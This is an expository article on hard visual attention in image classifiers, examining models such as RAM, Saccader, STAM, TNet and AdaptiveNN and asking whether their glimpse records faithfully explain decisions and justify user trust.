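# Hard visual attention: whether it makes vision models more interpretable, and whether the trust placed in them is justified

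## What hard attention is and why it is said to be interpretable

Hard visual attention is a design for computer vision models in which only selected parts of an image reach the stage that makes the decision. To name the bird in a photograph, for example, such a model might take one small square around the beak and another around the wing, and answer from those two squares alone. Engineers wanted this mainly to reduce computation, since the model handles a few squares instead of every pixel. They also had human sight in mind, where only the fovea, at the centre of the retina, picks up fine detail, so the eyes have to move to see one thing after another clearly. Interpretability was a further selling point, because a person can inspect the squares after the decision and see what the answer was based on.

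*FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) traces the deep-learning version of the idea to a 2014 model by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues. Its table of models that view an image through a series of fixations has 24 rows, the latest from 2026.

### Why image classifiers are hard to read

An image classifier takes in the pixels of an image and outputs a label, such as "junco" or "pneumonia". In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) write this process as ŷ = g(f(x)), where a feature extractor f turns the image x into features, which are long lists of numbers, and a final stage g turns the features into the predicted label ŷ. The rules inside f and g are learned rather than written by hand. Training adjusts millions of parameters until the labels come out right on a large set of examples, and the result is a complicated nonlinear function of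 all the pixels. An engineer can print out every parameter and still not know whether the bird or the branch under it led to the label "junco". Elsayed, Kornblith and Le (2019) note in *Saccader* that these functions are also unintuitive because changes to an image too slight for a person to notice can change the label.

The common remedy is a post-hoc explanation, which is computed after the fact for a model that wasn't designed to provide one. For images this is usually a saliency map, a heatmap whose bright areas should mark the pixels that mattered. The best-known challenge to such maps is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The researchers replaced a trained network's parameters with random values, layer by layer starting from the output, and recomputed the maps at each stage. A map that reflects what the network learned should degrade as that learning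 is erased. Maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM did change, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however many layers they randomized. Even an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained network, produced strikingly similar images. The dispute remains open. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 explanation methods on eight networks and found that rankings of methods established on convolutional networks, the older standard design, do not reliably carry over to vision transformers, the now dominant one.

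Much of the argument depends on the difference between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) require a faithful map to mark every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. For example, a heatmap can highlight a breast lesion even though altering the lesion hardly changes the prediction. A map can also be accurate but look wrong because the model relies on something with no medical meaning.

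Faithfulness is also hard to measure, because the result depends partly on how the patches are deleted. The usual test deletes patches in the order of their importance on the heatmap and tracks how fast the model's confidence falls. A faster fall gives a lower, better score. When Poolpol and colleagues filled the deleted patches of breast MRI scans with black, the best method scored 0.346, barely better than the 0.355 for deletion in random order. When they removed the same patches from the network's internal computation instead, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. The ranking of the methods also changed, and no method was best throughout.

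### Soft and hard attention

In vision models, attention is any mechanism that gives some parts of the input more influence than others. Soft attention multiplies every part of the image by a weight and passes it on, while hard attention passes on only the selected parts. *Near-Optimal Glimpse Sequences for Improved Hard Attention Neural Network Training* (Harvey, Teng and Wood, 2019) describes soft attention as rationing computation over a full sensory input and hard attention as rationing the input itself.

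If an image is cut into four patches, a soft-attention model might give them weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.08 and 0.02. It multiplies each patch's features by its weight and adds up the results, and later stages work from the sum. A hard-attention model keeps the first patch and withholds the other three. The two heatmaps would look much alike, with one bright patch and some dark ones, but in the soft model the fourth patch may still have affected the output because its features are part of the sum.

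One reason is that a patch adds its weight times its features to the sum, and features differ in size. Suppose the feature vector of the first patch has length 1 and that of the fourth has length 50. The first then contributes 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and the fourth 0.02 × 50 = 1.0, so the patch with the smallest weight adds more than the patch with the largest. The 50 is invented and rather extreme, but the effect is real. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured these lengths in BERT, a language model. On average they stayed within about 22% of their mean, so the weight is a tolerable rough guide much of the time. But in the part of the network where they varied most, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The marker that separates two passages of text also had very large weights but contributed little, because its vectors were short.

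Mixing is a more serious problem for images. The receptive field of a feature is the area of the image that can affect it, and in modern networks that area is often the whole picture. By the time a soft-attention model applies its weights, the features for the first patch may already carry information from the fourth. Reducing the fourth patch's weight to 0.02 does not remove that information from the first patch's features. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) call applying the weights at this stage late masking, and they add that the weights never reach zero. Soft attention normally computes each weight by raising e to the power of a score and dividing by the total over all patches, which gives a result above zero for any finite score.

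Experiments on text models point the same way. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) describes a model that judged a film review negative with most of its attention weight on the word "waste". A very different set of weights, with "was" prominent, gave practically the same verdict, and the two sets cannot both identify the word responsible. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's weight and a gradient-based measure of its importance was 0.37 in a model that mixes information across the sentence, and about 0.65 in one that processes each word separately, as one would expect if mixing caused much of the mismatch between weight and importance.

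"Attention is not not Explanation" was written in reply to the paper. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), it showed that the replacement weights did not perform as reliably as the learned ones, so the original experiments had not ruled out attention as an explanation. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) took a middle position, finding that attention weights predict importance noisily and are not a fail-safe indicator of it. That seems about right. In the example of the four patches, it means that a large soft weight is weak evidence that the model used a patch, and a small one doesn't prove that it didn't.

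### The parts of a hard-attention model

A glimpse is one patch of the image that the model selects and processes. The selector is the part of the model that chooses the location of each glimpse. The classifier, which some papers call the predictor, is the part that turns the glimpses into a label. The term "image classifier" refers to the whole model. The glimpse record is the list of glimpses, with their locations and order, that a user can inspect after a decision.

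The model of Harvey and colleagues is one of those that choose each glimpse based on earlier ones. At each step, a selector picks a pixel and the model crops a square around it. After T steps, the classifier gives each label θ a probability q(θ | y₁…y_T, l₁…l_T), where the y's are the contents of the glimpses and the l's are their locations. The classifier receives no other information about the image. For one set of face photographs, the model used five glimpses of 16 × 16 pixels from each 224 × 224 image, so the classifier received at most 1,280 of 50,176 pixels, or about 2.6%.

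### The case for calling it interpretable

The strongest argument that hard attention is interpretable is that the classifier cannot use what it never receives. Repainting every withheld part of a photograph cannot change the label or its probability, as long as the selector takes the same glimpses from the same places. A saliency map offers no such guarantee, because it is an estimate about the classifier made by a separate procedure. The glimpses are the classifier's actual input, so identifying them doesn't require choosing a colour to fill in removed parts of the image. Wan and colleagues divide the field into post-hoc methods and self-interpretable models, whose explanation is part of how they work, and hard attention models can reasonably be called self-interpretable.

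Aniraj and colleagues built a model to make this guarantee as strict as possible. Their selector processes the whole image and produces a mask of ones and zeros. For every patch marked zero, the classifier sets the attention score to minus infinity in each layer, which makes the weight exactly zero before any information from different patches can mix. They tested the model on images of objects pasted onto new backgrounds. When the backgrounds came from random object classes instead of the correct one, a vision transformer of the same size that receives the whole image (DINOv2) lost 6.0 percentage points of accuracy, while the masked model lost 2.4. Withholding pixels reduced the effect of the background but did not eliminate it, and the background could still affect the prediction through the selector, which received the whole image.

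Elsayed and colleagues write that a controller which selects the relevant parts of the input provides "interpretability by design", as an alternative to post-hoc methods of doubtful faithfulness. Their model, Saccader, reached 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, from glimpses that covered less than a third of each image, but it selected those glimpses using features from the whole image. Harvey and colleagues make the narrower and safer claim that a network's outputs are easier to understand if one knows which part of the image they were based on. They say this applies especially to their own design, which never accesses the full image.

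More recent papers go further. Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *EVA*, call post-hoc tools brittle and write that the scanpaths of hard-attention models (the sequences of places they glimpse) "form an auditable record" of the evidence requested for a decision. They also treat resemblance to human gaze as part of interpretability. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, describe the fixations of their much larger model, AdaptiveNN, as "a critical window" into its decision-making. They report that on chest X-rays, after training with only diagnostic labels, it fixated on lung lesions in agreement with clinicians.

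Agreement with a clinician or with human gaze makes a glimpse record plausible, but doesn't show that it is faithful. Faithfulness depends on the model's architecture. A model with the same architecture that fixated on a hospital's stamp in the corner of the X-ray would have an equally faithful record, and an auditor would learn more from that record than from one that looked right.

### The question about trust

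In their broader impact statement, Harvey and colleagues expect that wider use of hard attention would make decisions more interpretable, and that this may lead people to trust the systems more. They name the implications of that trust, and "whether it is justified by this level of interpretability", as a direction for research.

Their question contains at least three, and a model could do well on one of them and badly on another.

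- Is the record complete? The guarantee covers the pixels that reach the classifier. It does not cover whatever the selector took into account in choosing them, and in Saccader and the model of Aniraj and colleagues the selector has the whole image to go on.
- Does the record explain why the model gave that label? Two models could take the same glimpse of a wing, and one could respond to the pattern of the feathers while the other responds to a strip of water behind them. Their records would be identical.
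- Does the record justify trust? People may trust a model more after seeing a neat square around a beak. That trust is warranted only if the model really has the property they trust it for, and if that property is what caused the trust.

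## Models that choose each glimpse from earlier glimpses

A record of a model's glimpses is most likely to be complete when the selector receives only the glimpses already taken. The recurrent attention model (RAM) set the pattern for deep-learning models that work this way, and most later ones change some part of it.

### The recurrent attention model

*Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) describes a network that repeats the same four steps several times for each image. It carries its state, a list of 256 numbers, from one pass to the next.

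1. The glimpse sensor crops a small square of pixels around the current location.
2. The glimpse network turns the pixels and the coordinates of the location into one list of numbers, the glimpse embedding. It needs the coordinates because the same short stroke can be the top of a 7 or the bottom of a 2.
3. The core network combines the embedding gₜ with the previous state to produce a new one, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, gₜ). The state is all that the model retains from its glimpses.
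4. The location network computes a point from the state, and the model draws the next location at random from a bell curve centred on that point.

The first location is random, since there is no glimpse yet to base it on. After the last pass, the classifier turns the final state into a probability for each label. The location network is the selector in this design, and it uses the same state as the classifier.

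The researchers tested RAM on handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, using glimpses of 8 × 8. With one random glimpse, it got 42.85% of the digits wrong. The error fell to 6.27% with two glimpses and 1.29% with six, about the same as the 1.35% of a simple network that received the whole digit. On cluttered images, RAM did better than the models it was compared with. When the digit was placed in a 100 × 100 image among fragments of other digits, RAM with eight glimpses had an error of 10.83%, against 16.51% for a convolutional network of similar size that processed the whole image.

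### Training by trial and error

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a slight change in each parameter would change the error, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. This requires every step between the parameters and the error to be smooth. The model chooses a glimpse by drawing a location at random and copying the pixels there, and neither operation is smooth. Backpropagation can improve how the model processes a glimpse, but it can't show that a glimpse ten pixels to the left would have been better, because the model never took that glimpse.

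Mnih and colleagues therefore trained the location network with REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. The model classifies an image and receives a reward R of 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the locations it drew more likely if the result was better than expected, and less likely if it was worse. Averaged over M runs, the update is

∇J ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(lₜ | earlier glimpses) × (R − bₜ)

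where i counts the runs and t the glimpses. π is the probability that the selector gave to the location it drew, and ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that would make this location more likely. The baseline bₜ is a running estimate of the reward to expect at that point. If the baseline is 0.8, a correct answer gives a gentle push of 0.2 towards the locations used, and a wrong one gives a strong push of 0.8 away from them. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged but makes them less noisy.

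Much noise remains, because a single reward covers the whole run. If only the third of five glimpses contained anything useful, all five locations still share the credit, and the credit given to the other four averages out only over many runs. Harvey and colleagues write that this noise has made it hard to go beyond simple problems such as reading digits. Hassler and colleagues reduce the problem by giving each glipmse its own reward, equal to how much it lowers the model's classification error.

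A model can get around the missing slope by blending a sharp image near the chosen point with a blurred image everywhere else. A small shift in the point then changes the input smoothly, so backpropagation works. Hassler and colleagues report that researchers now use such designs less because they found randomly drawn locations easier to train. Blending would also make the record harder to read, because the classifier would receive a blurred version of everything outside the glimpse.

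### Why the record is complete

Withheld pixels can't affect the label if changing them leaves the glimpses the same, and in RAM it always does. Suppose two photographs differ only in a patch of background, the model takes no glimpse of that patch in the first photograph, and it runs on both with the same random numbers. The first location doesn't depend on the image, so it is the same for both. The pixels there are also the same, so the model's state and next location are too, and this repeats until the model produces the label. The patch therefore can't affect the label, even through the selector, whereas in the masked model of Aniraj and colleagues the background still could. The choice of location in RAM carries no information about the image beyond what is in the glimpses.

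A second run on the same X-ray with different random numbers could produce a different record and perhaps a different label. Pan and colleagues, whose EVA model also draws its locations at random, point out that one image can lead to several scanpaths, and that only repeated runs reveal the whole range. The record fully accounts for one decision, but an auditor who wants to know how the model generally treats that X-ray has to run it many times.

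### Coarse patches count as seen

At each location, RAM's original sensor takes several squares, each twice as wide as the last, and shrinks them all to the size of the smallest. For the 100 × 100 images, Mnih and colleagues used four squares, 12, 24, 48 and 96 pixels wide. A glimpse at the centre of such an image covers 92% of it, but someone shown only the sharp 12-pixel square would think the model had received 1.4%.

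In the widest square, each value stands for a block of about 8 × 8 pixels, which is probably too coarse to read a digit but fine enough to show where the ink is. A complete record must include these patches, which can matter a lot. According to *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026), the developers of FoveaTer, a model that combines a sharp centre with coarse surroundings, reported that the surroundings contributed most to its accuracy.

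Coarse surroundings aren't always needed. Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths*, trained a relative of RAM on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, using many patch sizes with and without coarse surroundings. The best accuracy was 65.31% with the sharp patch alone, 63.41% with moderate surroundings and 59.00% with wide ones. The paper also suggests that a wide view lets the model recognise an object without moving its gaze much, in which case the later glimpses would add little.

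Some newer sensors sample an even wider area. Hassler and colleagues space their 4,096 samples per glimpse so that even a glimpse at the edge of the image includes some from the opposite side. In *AdaGlimpse* (Pardyl, Wronka and colleagues, 2024), the selector chooses the size of each glimpse as well as its position, and it learned to take the entire image at low resolution as its first glimpse. The paper measures how much information the model has by counting captured pixels, so this first glimpse of 32 × 32 values counts as 2% of a 224 × 224 image even though it covers all of it. The record of glimpses is still complete, but after the first entry it can show only that the model never received the background in detail, not that the model ignored it.

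Harvey and colleagues use a single sharp square per glimpse. Their records can be taken at face value.

### Choosing the glimpse that should leave the least doubt

The only explanation for why RAM took a glimpse of a wing is that similar choices tended to be rewarded in training. Harvey and colleagues instead use an explicit rule from the statistics of experimental design. They treat each glimpse as an experiment and choose the one they expect to leave the least uncertainty about the label.

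Their measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the labels. With logarithms to base 2, two equally likely labels have an entropy of 1 bit and a certain label has 0. The entropy after a glimpse depends on what the glimpse contains, which nobody knows in advance, so the rule averages over the possibilities. The expected posterior entropy of a location l is

EPE(l) = E_{p(y|l)} [ H( p(θ | y, l) ) ]

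where θ is the label, y is what the glimpse might contain, and E denotes the average over y, weighted by probability. The rule picks the location with the lowest value. From the second glimpse on, all the probabilities also take the earlier glimpses into account.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a bird is equally likely to be a junco or a sparrow, and the model can take one glimpse, of either the beak or the tail. The beak is pale in 90% of the juncos and 10% of the sparrows. Half of the juncos show white tail feathers in the photograph, and none of the sparrows do.

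| Location | What the glimpse contains | Probability | Chance of junco afterwards | Entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | Pale | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.469 bits |
| Beak | Dark | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.469 bits |
| Tail | White feathers | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| Tail | No white feathers | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.918 bits |

The average is 0.469 bits for the beak and 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits for the tail. The rule picks the beak, even though only the tail could remove all doubt, because three times out of four the tail would leave much of it.

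No such table exists for real photographs, so Harvey and colleagues approximate it using 1.5 million images made by generative networks. To choose the next glimpse, they draw images from this collection that match the glimpses so far, as stand-ins for what the rest of the photograph might contain. They then take a trial glimpse from each stand-in at each candidate location. A separate network, trained to guess labels from partly blanked-out images, estimates the label probabilities for each trial, and they choose the location with the lowest average entropy. For faces, they used 200 stand-ins and 2,500 candidate locations, or half a million trial glimpses for every real one.

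Because that is far too slow for everyday use, the researchers ran the procedure on only 600 training images per face task, which took about ten days per task on a graphics processor. They then used what they call partial supervision, training a RAM-type model to imitate the resulting sequences on those images and using REINFORCE on the rest.

The rule chooses each glimpse because, among the available locations, it is expected to leave the least uncertainty about the label. This is a better explanation than saying that similar choices had good results, and a person can check it by comparing the expected entropy at the chosen location with the expected entropy elsewhere. But it strictly applies only to the training sequences, because the finished model doesn't compute any entropies when it classifies a new face. Its selector has learned to produce locations like those the rule picked, but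 isn't guaranteed to do so on a given image. The entropies also come from the separate network, so they measure the uncertainty in that network's predictions, not in those of the classifier that makes the final decision.

One shortcut for preparing the sequences also used the full training image. The record is still complete, because the finished model uses only its glimpses.

### Faces, birds and nearly random glimpses

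Harvey and colleagues compared plain RAM training with partial supervision on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They trained a separate model for each attribute, with five glimpses per image. Partial supervision cut average training time from 24,000 steps to 3,500 and raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 87.1%.

The researchers also mapped where the glimpses fell across the test set. Each model took its first glimpse from the same place in every photograph, because it had no information about the image yet. The plain model spread its remaining four glimpses almost uniformly over the picture, including the background, and seemed not to have learned where to direct them. The partly supervised model spread its remaining glimpses over the salient regions of the face.

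The faces sit in roughly the same position in every picture, so a selector that selected eyes or mouths would leave a visible concentration in these averaged maps. A selector that adapted to each photograph could in principle produce a flat average, but that is unlikely here.

The plain model's records are as complete as the other's, and they still have some use. Suppose a model looking for glasses answers "no glasses", but none of its five glimpses touched the eyes. The user then knows that the answer rests on something else, perhaps just on the fact that most people in the training photographs don't wear glasses. But the record can't show what was important. A square covers the left ear because a nearly random draw landed there, so it isn't evidence that the ear mattered.

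Good accuracy is no evidence that the selector works, because a model with almost undirected glimpses came within half a percentage point of the accuracy of one with sensible-looking glimpses. Some of the attributes are also rare, and a model can score well on those by nearly always answering "no".

On photographs of 200 bird species, a RAM model with a better starting point reached 56.3% accuracy, slightly above the 55.4% of partial supervision, but it needed 11,600 training steps compared with 640 for partial supervision. The researchers also trained a model to imitate hand-designed sequences of glimpses that went to the beak, eye, forehead, belly and feet, in that order. Its record of glimpses is probably the most convincing of the three to a person, but its accuracy was the lowest, at 52.0%.

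### Later models that never receive the whole image

*Probabilistic Hard Attention Model For Sequentially Observed Scenes* (Rangrej and Clark, 2021) applies a similar rule during classification, so the rule is the actual reason for each glimpse. At each step, a generative network produces 20 guesses at the features of the unseen regions. The model uses them to estimate how much a glimpse of each region would change its label probabilities, then looks at the region with the largest expected change, called the expected information gain. With exact probabilities, this gain equals the entropy before the glimpse minus the expected entropy after it, so the rule picks the same location as that of Harvey and colleagues. In the bird example, the gain is 0.53 bits for the beak and 0.31 for the tail.

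This design also produces a map of the expected gain at every candidate location, which a user could inspect alongside the glimpses. In one photograph of a car, the model predicted other kinds of vehicle until its glimpses had covered a headlight and a mirror, and it settled on the right label at the seventh glimpse. The map still depends on guesses about unseen regions, so when a guess is bad, the model has a bad reason for where it looks next.

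Rangrej and Clark also found poorly directed glimpses on images other than faces. An improved version of RAM did better than a model that took its glimpses at random on images of house numbers, but worse on four sets of natural photographs. This could be partly because RAM's classifier has to share its state with the selector, so the researchers ran a second test. They blanked out everything except the glimpses each model chose and gave the resulting images to the same ordinary network. On natural photographs, RAM's glimpses were still less useful than random ones, and those of the researchers' own model were the most useful.

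The largest test of this kind of design is in *Consistency driven Sequential Transformers Attention Model for Partially Observable Scenes* (Rangrej, Srinidhi and Clark, 2022). Its model, STAM, divides a 224 × 224 image into 49 squares and takes one at a time, starting from a random square. During training, a teacher network that receives the whole image supplies the label probabilities that STAM learns to match. After training, STAM uses only the squares it has taken, without the teacher. The paper compares STAM's choices with a random order and with two fixed orders that cover the centre of the image first, one in a spiral and one in a plus sign. After nine glimpses, STAM was more accurate than the best of these by 1.8 percentage points on ImageNet and 2.3 points on satellite images. Choosing each glimpse therefore helps, but a reasonable fixed order that covers the centre first would have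 achieved most of the accuracy.

It does seem possible to direct glimpses better. Hassler and colleagues report that models trained together with their selector beat models trained on random locations, even when those models were given the learned locations at test time. But Pan and colleagues warn that the more a strong feature extractor can get from any single glimpse, the less the model gains from choosing well, and the selector can collapse into uninformative behaviour.

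### The cost in accuracy

Choosing glimpses without first scanning the whole image doesn't appear to reduce accuracy. Rangrej and colleagues list six models that scan the whole image and then classify from selected parts. The best of these, PatchDrop, reached 76.00% accuracy on ImageNet from about 27,900 pixels per image. Without that scan, STAM reached 76.35% from 20,500 pixels and 78.25% from 27,700. Pardyl and colleagues later reached 77.54% from about 14,300 pixels, partly because their model could choose the size of each glimpse.

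Models that choose glimpses are usually less accurate than ordinary classifiers that use the whole image. On CIFAR-10, Rangrej and Clark's model was right about eight times in ten after seeing less than half of each image, while a network that received the whole image was right about nine times in ten. Perhaps the fairest comparison is by Pan and colleagues, on a 100-class version of ImageNet, because both models use the same feature extractor, MobileNet. It reached 80.36% with the whole image and 71.92% inside EVA, which gives it only glimpses and a coarse view of their surroundings. The original RAM reached 11.26% on the same images. In the same paper, EVA scored higher than a standard network on CIFAR-10, 79.77% to 78.00%, but 78% is weak for a network that receives the whole image, since the one Rangrej and Clark tested was right about nine times in ten.

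Accuracy also tends to fall as the record rules out more of the image. STAM used 27 of the 49 squares to reach 78.25% accuracy, so its record rules out less than half of the image. When Rangrej and colleagues let the model stop as soon as it gave some label a probability above 0.5, it used 7.5 squares on average, about 15% of the image, and its accuracy fell to 66.47%.

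## Models that scan the whole image before choosing

A selector that works only from earlier glimpses has no information about the image when it chooses its first one, and in a large image it may never find the relevant object. Wang and colleagues tested AdaptiveNN on Swedish road photographs of 960 × 1,280 pixels, in which the speed-limit signs are usually small and could be almost anywhere. Each glimpse is 192 × 192 pixels, or 3% of the photograph, and the model takes at most two, so without an overview it would find a sign only by luck.

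Letting the selector see more of the image can also make a model easier to train. A model that starts by looking in useless places rarely gets the label right, so it earns few rewards to learn from. Elsayed and colleagues point to DRAM, a deeper successor of RAM. When other researchers adapted DRAM to photographs of dog breeds, it gained little from any glimpse after the first. STAM has since done well on ImageNet without an overview, but the object is usually near the middle of those pictures. The case for an overview is stronger for large, cluttered scenes.

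The overview can be the full image or a reduced copy of it. For the glimpse record, it also matters whether only the selector receives the overview or the classifier does too.

### A reduced copy of the image

A low-resolution copy of the image is the overview that takes the least computation. The model in Katharopoulos and Fleuret's *Processing Megapixel Images with Deep Attention-Sampling Models* (2019) used such a copy of each road photograph to locate speed-limit signs. It found the signs even in some photographs where the copy was too coarse for anyone to read them. In those cases the copy could show where the sign was, but the model had to read the number from high-resolution patches.

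In other designs, the reduced copy of the image also helps determine the label. *Hard-Attention for Scalable Image Classification* (Papadopoulos, Korus and Memon, 2021) describes TNet, a model for satellite photographs and other large images. TNet shrinks an image of 896 × 896 pixels to 224 × 224, turns this copy into a feature vector and scores the regions of a grid laid over the copy. It then crops a few regions from the original, favouring those with high scores, and can repeat the process inside each crop. Finally, it averages the feature vectors of the crops and the reduced copy, and classifies the average.

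On ImageNet, TNet reached 74.12% accuracy with the copy and two crops. It reached 67.95% when the researchers left the copy out of the average and 67.29% with the copy alone, so the copy and the two crops were about equally useful. Both of the lower figures may underestimate how useful each is separately, because the network had learned to use them together. On satellite photographs, TNet reached 47.79% with the copy alone, while an ordinary network of the same type reached 62.8% from images of that size.

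The satellite photographs also show that the location a model chooses can carry little information. Nearly all the objects in them are at the centre, and TNet learned to look there whatever the image contained.

In *Exploring Budgeted Image Classification with Content-Sensitive Resource Allocation*, Papadopoulos (2026) later used TNet to spread a fixed computing budget over a batch of images. The model first labels every image from its reduced copy alone. The harder images then receive crops, while those with the most confident labels can stop at the first stage with an empty list of crops.

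### AdaptiveNN

AdaptiveNN also starts from a reduced copy of the image, and it has a learned rule for when to stop looking. The version built on a vision transformer processes a 288 × 288-pixel ImageNet photograph as follows.

1. A network processes a copy of 112 × 112 pixels, which Wang and colleagues call the glance. Its features form a grid, s₀, which is the model's first representation of the image.
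2. A value network uses the current grid sₜ to estimate how much further glimpses would reduce the model's error. If the estimate V(sₜ) is no higher than a threshold ηₜ, the model stops and classifies the grid.
3. Otherwise the policy network, which is the selector in this design, computes the next location from the same grid.
4. Another network processes a sharp square of 112 × 112 pixels at that location, called a fixation. The model adds the resulting features to the grid around the corresponding place, and returns to step 2.

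The policy network learns by reinforcement learning. The reward for each fixation is how much it reduces the classification error, so training needs only the image labels. Reductions from later fixations count too, but on ImageNet their weight halves with each further step. The value network learns to predict these rewards. After training, the policy network uses the centre of its bell curve instead of a random draw, so the same image always gives the same record, unlike in RAM or EVA.

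That holds only while the thresholds stay the same. Engineers choose thresholds that give the best accuracy for a given average amount of computation, and can change them later without retraining. A short record may therefore mean that the image was easy or that the computation budget was small. Wang and colleagues turned off early stopping for chest X-rays, where they considered efficiency less important.

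DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, uses 15.5 GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations) per image to reach 81.6% accuracy on ImageNet. AdaptiveNN, built from the same kind of network, matches that accuracy with 2.86 GFLOPs, a 5.4-fold reduction. With ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the computation falls from 12.1 to 3.37 GFLOPs.

The apparent saving in computation depends on the comparison. DeiT-S needs images enlarged to 384 × 384 pixels to reach 81.6%. At the usual 224 × 224, it reaches 79.9% using 4.61 GFLOPs, and AdaptiveNN matches that using 2.01, a reduction by a factor of 2.3. On the road photographs, where most of each image is irrelevant to the task, computation falls from about 76 GFLOPs to 2.7, a factor of 28.

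### Whether the glance belongs in the glimpse record

AdaptiveNN's glance covers the whole image, and features from that glance remain in the grid that the model classifies. Wang and colleagues' statement that the model "never senses the visual environment in its entirety" is therefore true only of the high-resolution pixels.

The glance also accounts for much of AdaptiveNN's accuracy. The model classified 74.2% of ImageNet images correctly with no fixations, 79.6% with one and 82.2% with four. At 2.91 GFLOPs per image, close to the setting at which it matches DeiT-S, it classified 14.3% of the images without any fixation and another 48.1% after one. A record of fixations alone would be blank for those 14.3%, even though the model had received the whole image at low resolution.

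The record should therefore begin with the glance. Although a thumbnail of the whole picture tells a user almost nothing about which details mattered, leaving it out would make the model look more selective than it is. If the record shows only a single fixation on a dog's head, a user would conclude that the label came from the head. But the model may already have identified the animal as some kind of terrier from the glance, and used the fixation only to narrow down the breed. With the glance included, the record can't show that the model ignored the background, which is also true of AdaGlimpse's record.

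Designers can avoid this by not passing the glance to the classifier. Wang and colleagues did so in a test where the model had to find particular handwritten digits scattered over a black image. They located the digits using only the features from the fixations, because the glance was too coarse to help identify them.

### BagNet

Saccader gives its selector the full image but strictly limits what reaches the classifier. It does this with BagNet, a type of network that Brendel and Bethge designed to make decisions easier to explain (*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, 2019).

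A convolutional network computes each feature from features near it in the layer below. A 3 × 3 convolution combines a position with its eight neighbours, so the receptive field grows with every such layer. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 convolutions with 1 × 1 convolutions, which process each position by itself. This limited the receptive field of the final features to a square 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version.

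BagNet then gives each of these patches a score for every class, and averages the scores over all N patches. The score of the whole image for class c is

S_c = (1/N) Σᵢ s_c(xᵢ)

where s_c(xᵢ) is the score of patch xᵢ. Each patch contributes exactly s_c(xᵢ)/N, whatever the rest of the image contains, so nobody needs a post-hoc method to estimate its influence. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the correct label was among the five highest-scoring ones for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17 × 17 it was 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in computer vision in 2012.

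The patch scores showed that BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera. Averaging the scores ignores how the parts fit together. Brendel and Bethge note that five unconnected wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

### How Saccader chooses its glimpses

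Saccader uses a BagNet with 77 × 77 pixel patches spaced 8 pixels apart, so a 224 × 224 pixel image has a 19 × 19 grid of possible locations, 361 in all. BagNet averages the scores of every patch, while Saccader averages only those of the few patches its selector picks.

The selector receives the features of all 361 patches. An attention network first combines the features of each patch with those of patches up to four grid steps away, so the result draws on a wider area than the 77 pixels behind each class score. A component called the Saccader cell then compares all the locations and gives each a score. The cell also keeps a grid with a 1 at each location the model has already visited and a 0 elsewhere. It subtracts 100,000 times this grid from the scores, so the model can't pick the same location twice. The model picks the location with the highest score, looks up that patch's class scores,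 and repeats the process.

The selector has the features of every patch before it picks the first location, so taking a glimpse gives it no new information. The order of the glimpses is essentially a ranking, and a user would be mistaken to read it as a search in which seeing the beak led the model to check the wing.

This design also saves no computation. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that Saccader uses about 19.5 GFLOPs whether it takes 2 glimpses or 30, slightly more than the 18.4 GFLOPs used by a BagNet that processes every patch. TNet used 3.6 GFLOPs to process the reduced copy of the image and one crop.

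Elsayed and colleagues trained the model in three stages, using only the image labels.

1. They trained the BagNet to classify images from the average score of all 361 patches.
2. They trained the selector to list locations in order of how high a score the patch there gave to any class. The BagNet supplied this order, so the selector started out with sensible places to look.
3. They trained the whole model together with six glimpses per image, using REINFORCE for the selector.

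When the researchers replaced the last stage, the trained selector, with a rule that took the patches with the highest class scores, the glimpses clustered around a few features and accuracy rose only slowly as they added more glimpses. The trained selector spread its glimpses more widely and was more accurate.

### Saccader's accuracy

With six glimpses, the basic Saccader reached 70.31% on ImageNet, while DRAM's best result was 67.5%, with eight. The best version of Saccader used NASNet, a stronger network, as the classifier. It chose patches using images shrunk from 331 × 331 pixels to 224 × 224, then cropped those patches from the larger images for NASNet to classify. It reached 75.03% with six glimpses that covered 29.47% of the image. This was a strong result for hard attention in 2019, although the best ordinary networks were already more accurate. STAM surpassed it in 2022, and AdaptiveNN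 reached 82.2% in 2025.

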